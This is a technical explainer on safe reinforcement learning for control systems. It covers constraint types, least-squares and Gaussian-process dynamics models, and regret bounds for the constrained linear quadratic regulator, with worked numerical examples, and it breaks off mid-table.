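# Linear and Gaussian-Process Dynamics Models in Safe Reinforcement Learning

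## What a known class of dynamics tells a safe learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the agent learns by changing this policy to maximise the total reward over time. Control engineers call the policy a controller and the action an input, and they usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward.

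Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is a poor method when errors cause damage. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect, in the stricter version from its first action. To respect a limit, the agent has to predict where an action will lead. That depends on the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state, the action and random noise. The agent does not fully know this rule, but its designers often know what kind of rule it is. Much of the theory assumes either that the dynamics are linear or that they are smooth enough for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to model them.

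An agent can learn online, by interacting with the system, or offline, from a fixed dataset that another controller produced. An online agent acts while it learns, so a bad model can cause damage immediately. Offline learning causes harm only after someone deploys the policy, but the agent cannot collect measurements that the dataset lacks.

### Three kinds of limit

"Safe" has at least three precise meanings in this literature, and a theorem that guarantees safety in one sense may give little assurance of safety in another. We write the safety limit as $g(x_t, u_t) \le 0$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action at step $t$.

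A robust constraint requires the inequality to hold at every step, for every disturbance in a bounded set. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay in its lane in any crosswind up to a stated strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank hard limits like this one as the strongest of three levels of safety.

A chance constraint requires only that

$$\Pr\big(g(x_t,u_t) \le 0\big) \ge p$$

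at each step. Heating control is an example: the controller should hold a room within a safe range of temperatures with high probability while using as little energy as possible, a case that Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use to motivate their theory. The words "at each step" matter. If violations are independent, a limit that holds with probability 0.99 at each step holds throughout a hundred steps with probability of only about 0.37. Schiffer and Janson want the limit to hold over the whole trajectory, so they divide the permitted failure probability among the steps.

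An expected-cost constraint limits an average over a whole episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $c$ is a cost and $d$ a budget. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay within its battery's capacity until it reaches a charging station. In the expected-cost version only the average trip has to fit, so the car may still run flat on some trips. Brunke and colleagues accordingly put expected-cost limits on their lowest level, where a method encourages safety at individual steps without guaranteeing it.

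The type of noise restricts which of these limits an agent can meet. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so, as Schiffer and Janson point out, no controller can keep the state inside a bounded region with certainty, even if it knows the dynamics perfectly. Robust constraints are therefore used with bounded disturbances, and the two probabilistic kinds with Gaussian noise.

### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

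An agent that starts with no information about the dynamics cannot certify any first action as safe. Schiffer and Janson study the simplest continuous case, in which the next position is $ax + bu + w$, where $x$ is the current position, $u$ is the action, $a$ and $b$ are unknown, and $w$ is random noise with mean zero. Suppose a drone is 1 metre from its target and the safe region extends 2 metres to either side of the target. For any action $u$ and any $b$, the dynamics with $a = 3 - bu$ carry the drone to 3 metres on average, which is outside the safe region. The agent cannot rule out these dynamics before it has acted.

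There is an exception when the drone is exactly at zero: the action $u = 0$ keeps its expected position at zero for every $a$ and $b$. But the next observation is pure noise, so it gives the agent no information about $a$ or $b$, and the same noise pushes the drone off zero.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) considers agents with a limit on expected cost and also notes that an agent with no information about the system cannot ensure a high probability of avoiding violations while it explores. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly call safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, because there is then no basis for certifying any policy as safe.

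More data alone would not fix this. Without an assumption that connects one input to another, a thousand harmless transitions give no information about the next one unless it repeats an earlier state and action exactly. The agent therefore needs prior knowledge both to justify its first action and to generalize from actions it has tried to actions it has not. A known class of dynamics mainly supports this generalization, and linear dynamics support it about as strongly as any class can.

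### Linear dynamics and least squares

Dynamics are linear when

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, usually unknown. The standard estimate picks the matrices that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Collect the observed states and actions as the columns of a matrix $M$, each column holding one state stacked on the action taken there, and collect the states that followed as the columns of $X^+$. Then, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out in their tutorial, the least-squares estimate is

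$$[\hat A, \hat B] = X^+ M^\top (M M^\top)^{-1}.$$

A linear model has a finite, often small, number of unknown coefficients. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, there are $12 \times 16 = 192$. Each observed transition gives 12 equations, so without noise, 16 sufficiently varied transitions would determine the linear dynamics everywhere, including at speeds the drone has never flown.

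"Sufficiently varied" means that $MM^\top$ has an inverse, which cautious control can prevent. If the agent only follows one trusted linear controller, $u = -Kx$, its actions are a fixed multiple of its states, so the matrix has no inverse and the data determine only the combination $A - BK$. The agent learns how the system behaves under that controller but cannot work out what a different one would do. To separate $A$ from $B$, it has to deviate from the controller, for example by adding small random perturbations to its actions, and it must stay far enough inside the limits that each deviation doesn't cross them. Some linear systems are hard to learn even from well-varied data. Schoellig and colleagues cite a result that the worst-case amount of data needed is exponential in certain cases.

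For safety the estimate matters less than its error. Write $\Delta_A = A - \hat A$ and $\Delta_B = B - \hat B$. Statistical theory gives bounds on the size of these errors, or an ellipsoid that contains them with a chosen probability. The true system then behaves like the estimated one with a larger disturbance,

$$\tilde w_t = \Delta_A x_t + \Delta_B u_t + w_t ,$$

and a controller that leaves a margin for the largest possible $\tilde w_t$ respects the original limit. With more data the margin shrinks towards what the noise alone requires. The error terms also grow in proportion to the state and the action, so the margin is widest for large states and vigorous actions.

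### Gaussian processes

Few machines are linear over their whole operating range. A Gaussian process (GP) model assumes no particular formula for the dynamics and puts a probability distribution on the function itself. Let $z = (x,u)$ be a state-action pair, and let $f(z)$ be one coordinate of the next state without the noise. In a GP, the values of $f$ at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean function $m(z)$ and the kernel $k(z,z')$ determine this distribution. The mean is the best guess of $f(z)$ before any data, and the kernel is the covariance between $f(z)$ and $f(z')$.

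Given $n$ noisy observations $y$ at inputs $Z$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the updated distribution is again a GP. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_n(z) = m(z) + k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big(y - m(Z)\big),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

Here $k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and each observed input, and $K_n$ is the table of kernel values among the observed inputs. The mean is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed values and their prior guesses. The variance is its prior value $k(z,z)$ minus the part explained by the data. It does not depend on the observed values $y$, as Rasmussen and Williams (2006) note in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes. An agent that takes its kernel as given can therefore work out, before it acts, how much a measurement at a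 given input would reduce its uncertainty. For a state with several coordinates, the usual approach is to fit a separate GP to each.

"Gaussian" refers to two different things in these formulas. Gaussian noise is an assumption about $w_t$, a new random disturbance at each step, while the Gaussian process is a model of $f$, a fixed function that the agent does not know. Repeated measurement reduces uncertainty about $f$ but does not reduce the noise. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred observations at one input reduce the standard deviation of $f$ there to 0.01, but the noise in the next observation still has a standard deviation of 0.1. Neither assumption implies the other. Linear dynamics can have Gaussian noise, and Vignola and colleagues, who model the dynamics with GPs, state their assumption about the noise separately from their assumption about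 the function.

The choice of kernel does most of the work. A common default is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Functions drawn from this GP are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn family of kernels has an extra parameter that permits rougher functions. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, a practical guide to the subject, warns that a squared-exponential model will not in general extrapolate further than about one length scale from the data.

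Safety proofs usually need something firmer than "the dynamics are a random draw from this GP". They need a statement about the one true function, and it comes as a bound on a norm. Every kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, made up of weighted sums $f = \sum_i c_i k(\cdot, z_i)$ and the limits of such sums. For a finite sum the squared RKHS norm is

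$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j c_i c_j\, k(z_i,z_j).$$

The norm limits both how large the function gets and how fast it changes. For its size, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive $|f(z)| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(z,z)}$. The same argument, applied to the difference between two inputs, gives

$$|f(z)-f(z')| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(z,z)+k(z',z')-2k(z,z')}.$$

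With a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance and length scale, a function needs a norm $\|f\|_k$ of at least 0.76 to rise by 1 over a distance of 2, and at least 10 to rise by the same amount over a distance of 0.1. A designer who asserts that $\|f\|_k \le B$ is therefore asserting a limit on how steeply the dynamics can change.

The two ways of reading a GP are not quite equivalent. Kanagawa and colleagues show that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel, a random draw from the GP falls outside it with probability one. Draws are slightly rougher than the functions in the RKHS. But the same formulas apply under both readings. For observations without noise, the GP's standard deviation at $z$ is exactly the worst prediction error over all functions of norm 1. The standard deviation is therefore meaningful even if the dynamics were not drawn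 at random. The confidence bounds in the safety proofs build on this by multiplying the standard deviation by a factor that depends on $B$.

### From a straight line to a smooth curve

A linear model with a Gaussian prior on its coefficients is a special case of a GP. If $f(z) = z^\top \theta$ and $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, then the values of $f$ at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between $f(z)$ and $f(z')$ is $z^\top \Sigma z'$. This is a GP with a linear kernel, and fitting it is the same calculation as Bayesian linear regression. Its mean prediction is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, which approaches ordinary least squares as the prior widens. In one dimension, with $k(z,z') = zz'$, the RKHS norm of the function $\theta z$ is $|\theta|$, so a bound on the norm bounds the size of the slope.

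The same algebra covers curves that are linear in their coefficients if we replace the inputs with a fixed list of features, such as powers or sines of $z$. Rasmussen and Williams show that the squared-exponential kernel corresponds to Bayesian linear regression on infinitely many features. The models range from ones with strong assumptions and few unknowns to ones with weak assumptions and unlimited flexibility.

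A small calculation shows what the position on this scale does to an agent. Suppose it has made one observation, the value 0.5 at input 1, with noise variance 0.01 and a prior mean of zero. One model uses the linear kernel $zz'$. The other uses the squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale. The posterior formulas give these predictions, each with its standard deviation:

| Input | Linear kernel | Squared-exponential kernel |
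|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 ± 0.20 | 0.30 ± 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.49 ± 0.30 | 0.07 ± 0.99 |

The two models make the same prediction at the observed input. At input 3, which the agent never visited, the single observation reduced the linear model's standard deviation from 3 to about 0.30. It reduced the squared-exponential model's only from 1 to about 0.99, because input 3 is two length scales from the observed input.

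If the output must also stay above zero, the agent accepts an input only when the prediction minus two standard deviations is positive. Every positive input passes under the linear model, but only inputs between about 0.78 and 1.22 pass under the squared-exponential model. The agent using the second model can still expand this range by measuring near its edge. If it tries input 1.2 and measures an output of 0.6, the upper edge moves to about 1.6, and it can repeat the step from there. It eventually reaches input 3 if the true output stays above zero all the way there, but it needs further measurements to certify inputs that the linear agent could already accept.

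The linear agent's confidence about input 2 is justified only if the true dynamics are linear. If the true curve bends below zero there, the linear model's narrow error bar is wrong, and the one observation would not reveal the error. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a car on unknown terrain whose height follows a cosine, using data with a gap in the middle. Bayesian linear regression on periodic features that match the terrain predicts reliably across the gap. A GP with tuned settings is a workable substitute, though its error bars are wider there. With the wrong features or badly set kernel parameters, either method can give wrong predictions with narrow error bars, so the squared-exponential model is safer than the linear one only in that it assumes less.

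### A physical model as the starting guess

The calculation above set the prior mean to zero, which wastes what engineers know. Most robots come with at least a rough model from mechanics. The remedy is to split the dynamics into a known part and a correction,

$$f(z) = f_{\text{known}}(z) + f_{\text{learned}}(z),$$

and to fit only the correction. In the GP formulas the physical model becomes the prior mean $m$, and the data enter through $y - m(Z)$, the amounts by which the model missed. The same trick works for least squares: subtract the model's predictions first and regress on what remains.

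The benefit can be large. In the worked example, suppose physics suggests $f(z) = 0.5z$, and the designers believe the error in this has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a squared-exponential kernel for the error, the prediction at input 3 becomes 1.50 ± 0.10, and the agent can certify that input immediately. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the designers' figure of 0.1 rather than from the observation.

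Physical models are sometimes less accurate than they seem. Rasmussen and Williams compare methods for predicting the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from recorded positions, velocities and accelerations. This is the inverse of the usual dynamics problem, since it predicts force from motion. On a scale where guessing the average scores about 1, a physics-based rigid-body model had an error of 0.104, linear regression 0.075 and a GP 0.011. The arm is light, flexible and hydraulic, which violates the assumptions of rigid-body mechanics. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the physics-based model, because its parameters were fitted to a much larger dataset, and refitting them on the same training data might well have given a lower error than linear regression. Still, the GP's lead is large enough to suggest that the physical model leaves substantial error for the correction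 term to reduce.

A safety proof requires the designers to state how wrong the physical model can be. Vignola and colleagues place the norm bound $B$ on the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean, rather than on the dynamics themselves. The prior mean can come from a simulator or from earlier data. With a simulator, $B$ bounds the gap between simulation and reality, and a good simulator makes a small $B$ defensible. The designers choose $B$ by judgement, and the proof assumes it is correct.

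### Two gains and an entry price

A safe learner that knows the class of its dynamics needs less data, because each observation gives information about many inputs. It can also eventually certify a larger set of behaviour using only actions it has already certified. This second benefit is specific to safe learning. An ordinary agent can try anything, so it needs to explore only to find reward, but a safe agent's best policy may lie outside the set it can currently certify. *ActSafe* (2024), an algorithm for safe exploration with a learned model, therefore first enlarges the set of safe policies and only then pursues reward.

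Neither gain is enough to choose a safe first action, because $a$ and $b$ could still be anything even when the drone is known to be linear. Almost every method therefore also requires a policy that is safe from the start. Schiffer and Janson assume both a bounded range for each unknown coefficient and a known controller that keeps the system within its limits while learning begins. *DOPE* (2021), an algorithm for problems with expected-cost limits, assumes a safe baseline policy for the same reason. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* suggests imitating an expert's demonstrations as one way to get such a baseline, and also requires the baseline's expected cost to be below the limit by a known margin. This margin gives the agent room to deviate from the baseline and learn.

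Vignola and colleagues use a norm bound to confine the true dynamics to a band around the prior mean, with half-width $B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ at each input $z$. To have a starting policy, they assume that at least one policy meets the cost limit, with some margin, for every function inside the band. A cautious policy may well do so when an accurate simulator keeps the band narrow, but a poor simulator widens the band, perhaps so much that no policy qualifies and the algorithm cannot start.

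The starting policy can also serve as a backup. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent explores optimistically with a learned model and falls back on a conservative policy when necessary. When the agent plans in simulation, an episode ends as soon as the fallback takes over. The agent then gets no further reward, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when there is a safe alternative with higher reward.

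Schiffer and Janson write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody has quantified exactly how much prior knowledge guaranteed safety requires, even though many algorithms depend on such knowledge. Their own assumption is close to the minimum for their one-dimensional problem. Apart from terms that vanish as the time horizon grows, it requires only that the designers can name one safe controller.

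## Proofs for linear dynamics with limits at every step

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost. At each step the agent pays

$$\ell(x_t,u_t) = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t ,$$

where the known matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of being away from the target and the price of effort. If the agent knows $A$ and $B$ and faces no limits, the best controller is linear, $u = -Kx$, and textbooks give a formula for $K$. The constrained LQR adds limits on the state and the action at every step. Schiffer and Janson point out that the optimal controller then has no closed form, even with known dynamics.

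In the learning version $A$ and $B$ are unknown, and the agent has to control the system while it learns. Theorists score it by its regret,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_t,u_t) - T J^* ,$$

where $J^*$ is the average cost per step of a benchmark controller that knows the dynamics. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average cost approaches the benchmark's. Without limits, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. A problem with very loose limits is practically an unconstrained one, so no safe learner can beat that rate in general. Whether a safe learner can match it was open until recently, and the answer still depends on what "safe" means and on the choice of benchmark.

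### A region that contains the true system

A safe controller needs a bound on the error of the least-squares estimate. Stack the state and action into one vector $z_t$, write $\Theta = [A, B]$, and let $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} z_s z_s^\top$ for a small $\lambda > 0$. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, then with a probability that the designer chooses,

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(\hat\Theta - \Theta)\, V_t\, (\hat\Theta - \Theta)^\top\big] \le r_t ,$$

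where $r_t$ grows only logarithmically with time. This is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions in which the data varied a lot and wide in the others.

For a one-dimensional system, Schiffer and Janson turn the ellipsoid into a box. The errors in $a$ and $b$ are both at most

$$\varepsilon = G_t \sqrt{\frac{\max(V_{11},V_{22})}{V_{11}V_{22}-V_{12}^2}} ,$$

where $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ are the sums of squared states and squared actions (plus $\lambda$), $V_{12}$ is the sum of their products, and $G_t$ is another slowly growing factor. If the agent only follows one linear controller, the denominator stays close to zero and the box does not shrink.

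If the region contains the true system, a controller that respects the limits for every system in the region also respects them for the true one. Designing such a controller is simple in one dimension.

### One coefficient and one limit

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the agent uses $u = -Kx$. The state then follows $x_{t+1} = c x_t + w_t$, where $c = a - bK$ is the closed-loop coefficient. If $|c| < 1$, the variance of the state settles at $1/(1-c^2)$. Suppose also that the state must satisfy $x \le 3$ with probability at least 0.95 at each step. A Gaussian variable with mean zero stays below 1.645 standard deviations with that probability, so the variance can be at most $(3/1.645)^2 \approx 3.33$, which means $|c|$ can be at most about 0.836.

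If the agent knows $c$ only to within 0.05, it must keep its estimate of $c$ at or below about 0.786, because the true value could be 0.836, which is the limit. This margin worsens performance. For example, take $a = b = 1$ and suppose the goal is only to minimize effort, measured by the average of $u^2$ per step. A gentler controller always uses less effort, so the best safe controller has $c$ exactly at the limit of 0.836, where the average is 0.089. At $c = 0.786$, the average is 0.120.

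If an agent's best controller lies well inside the limit, however, a small error only makes the gain slightly wrong. For example, with cost $x^2 + u^2$, the best gain is $K = 0.618$, which gives $c = 0.382$.

| Error or margin in $c$ | Extra cost per step, limit not binding | Extra cost per step, limit binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0074 | 0.0305 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0060 |

When the error falls fivefold, the extra cost falls about 24-fold if the limit does not bind, but only about fivefold if it does. When the limit does not bind, the cost is nearly flat around the best controller, so small mistakes add little to it. When the limit binds, the best controller operates right at the limit, and the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to the distance the agent keeps from it.

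A robust limit is stricter. Suppose the noise is always $+1$ or $-1$, which also has variance 1, and the state must never exceed 3. In the worst case, every disturbance pushes the same way and the state approaches $1/(1-|c|)$, so the coefficient can be at most 0.667.

### System-level synthesis and robust limits

With several state variables, the worst case depends on powers of the matrix $A - BK$. The set of safe gains $K$ is then not convex, so there is no reliable way to search it for the cheapest one. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, avoid the difficulty with a technique called system-level synthesis. They optimise the response of the whole closed loop to disturbances and recover the controller afterwards. For a system that starts at zero,

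$$x_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \Phi_x(t)\, w_{k-t}, \qquad u_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \Phi_u(t)\, w_{k-t},$$

so $\Phi_x(t)$ describes how a disturbance from $t$ steps ago affects the state now. Some linear controller, possibly one with memory, produces any pair of stable responses that satisfies $\Phi_x(1) = I$ and $\Phi_x(t+1) = A\Phi_x(t) + B\Phi_u(t)$. If no coordinate of the disturbance exceeds $\sigma_w$ in size, the limit $f^\top x_k \le b$ holds for every possible sequence of disturbances exactly when

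$$\sigma_w \sum_{t=1}^{k} \|f^\top \Phi_x(t)\|_1 \le b .$$

This condition is convex in the responses, and so is the cost.

The agent must design the responses for $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, and on the true system the model error feeds back like an additional disturbance. Dean and colleagues bound the strength of this feedback by a number $\tau < 1$ and tighten every limit accordingly. For a system that starts at zero, the design must leave room for disturbances about $1/(1-\tau)$ times as large as the real ones, or 25% larger if $\tau = 0.2$. They prove that any solution of the tightened problem stabilises the true system and keeps it within its limits. Finding a solution is therefore enough, and the designer does not have to compute an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under the controller.

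A common alternative is to count the model error as part of the disturbance, as in the previous section, and bound the sum using the largest permitted state and action. Dean and colleagues observe that this bound gets looser as the permitted region grows, so enlarging the region can make the controller more conservative. Their own bound does not depend on the size of the region, though it does depend on the system's initial state.

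To learn, the agent adds bounded random noise $\eta$ to the actions of a safe controller. After $N$ steps the error in $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ is at most of order

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma_\eta$ is the size of the added noise, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of state variables and actions. Halving the exploration noise therefore quadruples the number of steps that the bound requires. But the noise also disturbs the system, so the controller has to leave room for it, and tighter limits allow less exploration.

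Dean and colleagues simulated a double integrator, a system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose action changes the velocity. The states had to stay between −8 and 8 and the actions between −4 and 4, with disturbances of up to 0.1. Starting from a model with errors of 0.1, they found controllers that kept the states and actions within these limits while adding exploration noise of up to 0.5.

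The guarantee on cost needs a more accurate model than the guarantee on safety. It compares the learned controller with one that knows the dynamics but obeys even tighter limits. In this example, no such controller exists when the model error is 0.05 or more, but when the error is 0.03 or less, one exists and is close to optimal. An agent can therefore be provably safe even when the theory gives no bound on its cost.

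### Disturbance-action policies and the two-thirds power

Dean and colleagues bound the cost of the final controller, not the cost of the whole run. Li, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*, bound the regret of an agent that learns during a single run, without restarts. It uses disturbance-action policies,

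$$u_t = -K x_t + \sum_{k=1}^{H} M_k\, \hat w_{t-k} ,$$

where $K$ is a fixed stabilising gain and $\hat w_{t-k}$ is the agent's reconstruction of a past disturbance, the gap between the state it observed and the state it predicted. The agent optimises the matrices $M_k$. States and actions depend almost linearly on them, so the limits are again convex.

The algorithm alternates between exploring and exploiting. In an exploration phase, the agent adds random perturbations and then refits the model. It then computes the optimal policy for the estimated system, subject to limits tightened to allow for model error, and follows that policy until the next exploration phase.

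Switching between two policies can break a limit even if each is safe when used from the start of a run, because the new policy takes over in a state that it would never have produced. Li and colleagues therefore include a routine that moves from the old policy to the new one in small steps.

One proof gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against the best linear controller that respects the limits. It assumes bounded noise and a small initial set of possible systems.

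The exponent follows from the price of the margin. Suppose the agent explores for $N$ steps, at a constant cost per step, and then exploits. Its model error is about $1/\sqrt N$. If the limit binds, the extra cost per step is proportional to the error, so the total is about

$$N + \frac{T}{\sqrt N} ,$$

which is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Without a binding limit the extra cost is proportional to the squared error. The total is then $N + T/N$, and the best choice is $N = \sqrt T$. In a run of a million steps, the safe agent would explore for about 10,000 steps and then pay about 10,000 more for its margin, whereas the unconstrained agent would explore for about 1,000. The same arithmetic may explain why Schiffer and Janson credit Dean and colleagues with a $T^{2/3}$ regret bound as well, although their paper states its guarantee as a bound on the learned controller's cost.

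A safe learner can escape this arithmetic if its model keeps improving after the exploration phase, at no extra cost.

### Safety corrections as free exploration

Schiffer and Janson found such a source of information in the safety corrections themselves. They study one-dimensional systems and limit the expected next position:

$$D_L \le a x_t + b u_t \le D_U .$$

A limit on the expected position makes sense even when the noise is unbounded. If the noise never exceeds some bound, this limit is equivalent to a robust limit on the actual position, with the boundaries moved inwards by that bound.

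A truncated linear controller takes the action $-Kx$ unless that would send the expected position past a boundary. In that case it takes the action that puts the expected position on the boundary, for example $(D_U - ax)/b$ at the upper one. The graph of its action against position is a straight line with bent ends, and the bends help the agent learn.

With $a = b = 1$, $K = 0.5$ and $D_U = 0.6$, the linear action at state 1 is −0.5 and the expected next position is 0.5, which the limit allows. At state 2, the linear action of −1 would lead to 1, which exceeds the limit, so the controller takes −1.4 instead. Suppose the agent visits each state $m$ times. Under the purely linear controller, $V_{11}V_{22} - V_{12}^2$ is $6.25m^2 - 6.25m^2 = 0$ (ignoring $\lambda$), so the agent cannot estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. With the correction, the difference is $0.16m^2$ and the error bound is about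 $5.6\,G_t/\sqrt m$. Obeying the limit is enough here to make the model error shrink at the fastest rate that ordinary sampling allows, without added exploration noise.

The 2024 algorithm starts with a warm-up, in which the agent follows a known safe controller and adds a small random perturbation to each action. It then works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each round, it refits the model and finds the best benchmark controller for it. At each step, it clips that controller's action to the range that is safe for every system in its confidence box. If the noise is large enough to make the agent clip in a constant fraction of steps, regret is of order $\sqrt T$. Gaussian noise meets this condition if the boundaries do not move outwards as $T$ grows. For smaller noise, the paper proves only a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

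In a 2025 follow-up paper, Schiffer and Janson close this gap for truncated linear controllers. The agent explores for $\sqrt T$ steps, which gives an accuracy of about $T^{-1/4}$, and then compares the size of the noise with the boundaries. If the noise is large, the agent clips often, and the clipping itself provides exploration that speeds up learning. If the noise is small, the agent uses the best unconstrained controller and clips it only when necessary. The probability of clipping is then at most about $T^{-1/4}$ per step, and each clipped action adds about $T^{-1/4}$ to the regret. Over a million steps, that comes to roughly 32,000 clipped actions at 0.03 each, or 1,000 in total. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in both cases.

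The proof does not extend directly to more dimensions, because clipping works only if one action can bring the expected state back inside the limits. In the double integrator of Dean and colleagues, an action changes the velocity immediately but affects the position only one step later, so no action can stop a position that is about to cross a boundary.

### The square-root rate in many dimensions

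Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, reach regret of order $\sqrt T$ in any number of dimensions by changing the kind of limit, requiring each limit $\alpha^\top z_t \le \beta$ to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. They assume Gaussian noise with a known covariance $W$, a known bound on the size of $A$ and $B$, and a known linear policy that is stable and meets every limit with some margin. The agent can build that policy into the system, so that doing nothing becomes the safe action.

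Their method describes a policy by the covariance $\Sigma$ that it produces in the stacked state and action. In the long run $z_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero, and the limit holds exactly when

$$\alpha^\top \Sigma\, \alpha \le \frac{\beta^2}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)^2} ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. In the one-dimensional example the right-hand side was 3.33. The expected cost is also linear in $\Sigma$, and so is the condition for a steady state, $\Sigma_{xx} = \Theta \Sigma \Theta^\top + W$. Finding the best policy for a known system is therefore a semidefinite program, the minimisation of a linear function over matrices without negative eigenvalues. Efficient algorithms for such programs exist.

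After a warm-up with small random actions, the agent works in phases. A new phase begins only when the determinant of $V_t$ has doubled, which means the agent has learned a substantial amount. This happens about $\log T$ times in a run.

At the start of each phase, the agent estimates $\Theta$ by least squares, leaving out data from the last $\rho$ steps, where the delay $\rho$ is of order $\log T$. If it used the latest data, its policy would depend on the same noise that has just moved the state, so the state would no longer be Gaussian and the formula for the limit would fail. With the delay, the policies of the last $\rho$ steps depend only on older data, and given those data, the current state is exactly Gaussian.

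Next, the agent solves an optimistic semidefinite program for a covariance $\Sigma^o$. It minimises the expected cost subject to the limits and to a relaxed steady-state condition,

$$\Sigma_{xx} \succeq \hat\Theta \Sigma \hat\Theta^\top + W - \eta\,\langle V^{-1}, \Sigma\rangle I ,$$

where $\succeq$ means that the difference of the two sides has no negative eigenvalues, and $\langle V^{-1}, \Sigma\rangle$ is the trace of $V^{-1}\Sigma$. The last term covers the possible error in $\hat\Theta$. With high probability every steady state of the true system satisfies the relaxed condition, so $\Sigma^o$ costs essentially no more than the best safe policy. But it may be unsafe, because the program assumes that the uncertainty resolves in the agent's favour.

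The agent therefore scales $\Sigma^o$ back towards the covariance $\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ of the known safe policy. It takes $\bar\Sigma = \phi\,\Sigma^o + (1-\phi)\,\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ with the largest $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$\alpha^\top \bar\Sigma\, \alpha + \mu\,\langle V^{-1}, \bar\Sigma\rangle \le \xi .$$

Here $\xi$ is slightly smaller than the true bound, and the term with $\mu$ penalizes uncertainty. Suppose in one dimension $\xi$ is about 3.33, the optimistic variance is 3.3 with a penalty of 0.6, and the safe variance is 1.5 with a penalty of 0.1. Then $\phi$ is about 0.75. As data accumulate, the penalties shrink and $\phi$ approaches 1. $\phi$ stays above zero because the safe policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

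Finally, the agent moves its target slowly towards $\bar\Sigma$. At each step it covers a fraction of order $1/\sqrt T$ of the remaining distance, or about a thousandth in a run of a million steps. The real covariance lags behind the target, but the slow changes keep the lag small enough for the limits to hold at every step, which solves the problem Li and colleagues had when they changed policies. The target determines the agent's action, which is a linear function of the state, plus random noise if the target covariance requires it.

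The rate improves because the penalty $\langle V^{-1}, \Sigma\rangle$ measures uncertainty only for the states and actions that the policy would produce. To check the safety of one linear controller, the agent needs to know only $A - BK$, which it can learn without separating $A$ from $B$. Each step adds data in the directions that the policy uses, and Hutchinson and colleagues prove that the sum of these uncertainties over the run grows only logarithmically. The multiplier $\mu$ and the total performance loss from scaling back are both of order $\sqrt T$. The agent moves to an unfamiliar policy only when the optimistic program estimates that it would perform better.

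### What the rates leave out

At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the rate $T^{2/3}$ gives 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ gives 1,000, constants and logarithms aside. The four regret results differ in more than their rates:

| Result | State | Limit | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Many dimensions | Robust, bounded noise | Best safe linear controller | $T^{2/3}$ |
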